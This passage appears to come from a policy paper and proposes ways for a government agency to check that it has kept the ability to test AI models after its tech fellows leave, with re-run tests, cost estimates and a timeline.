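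The most direct measure of lasting capacity is whether the agency can repeat the work without help. Three months before a fellow leaves, colleagues could rerun the fellow's test from its written protocol, which would leave time to find and write down any missing steps. The colleagues and the fellow should each run it several times, because scores vary by chance. A year later, the agency could repeat the exercise on a newer model and record every call it makes to a former fellow or a contractor. Two people working for two weeks would cost about $27,000, based on IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for an employee.

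An agency that judged itself only on retention might convert weak fellows to improve its numbers, so it should track the work as well as the people. The repeat tests would also give much earlier results. The first Tech Force fellows will reach the five-year mark in May 2033, after two more presidential inaugurations, but agencies could run the first repeat tests in early 2028, before those fellows leave.
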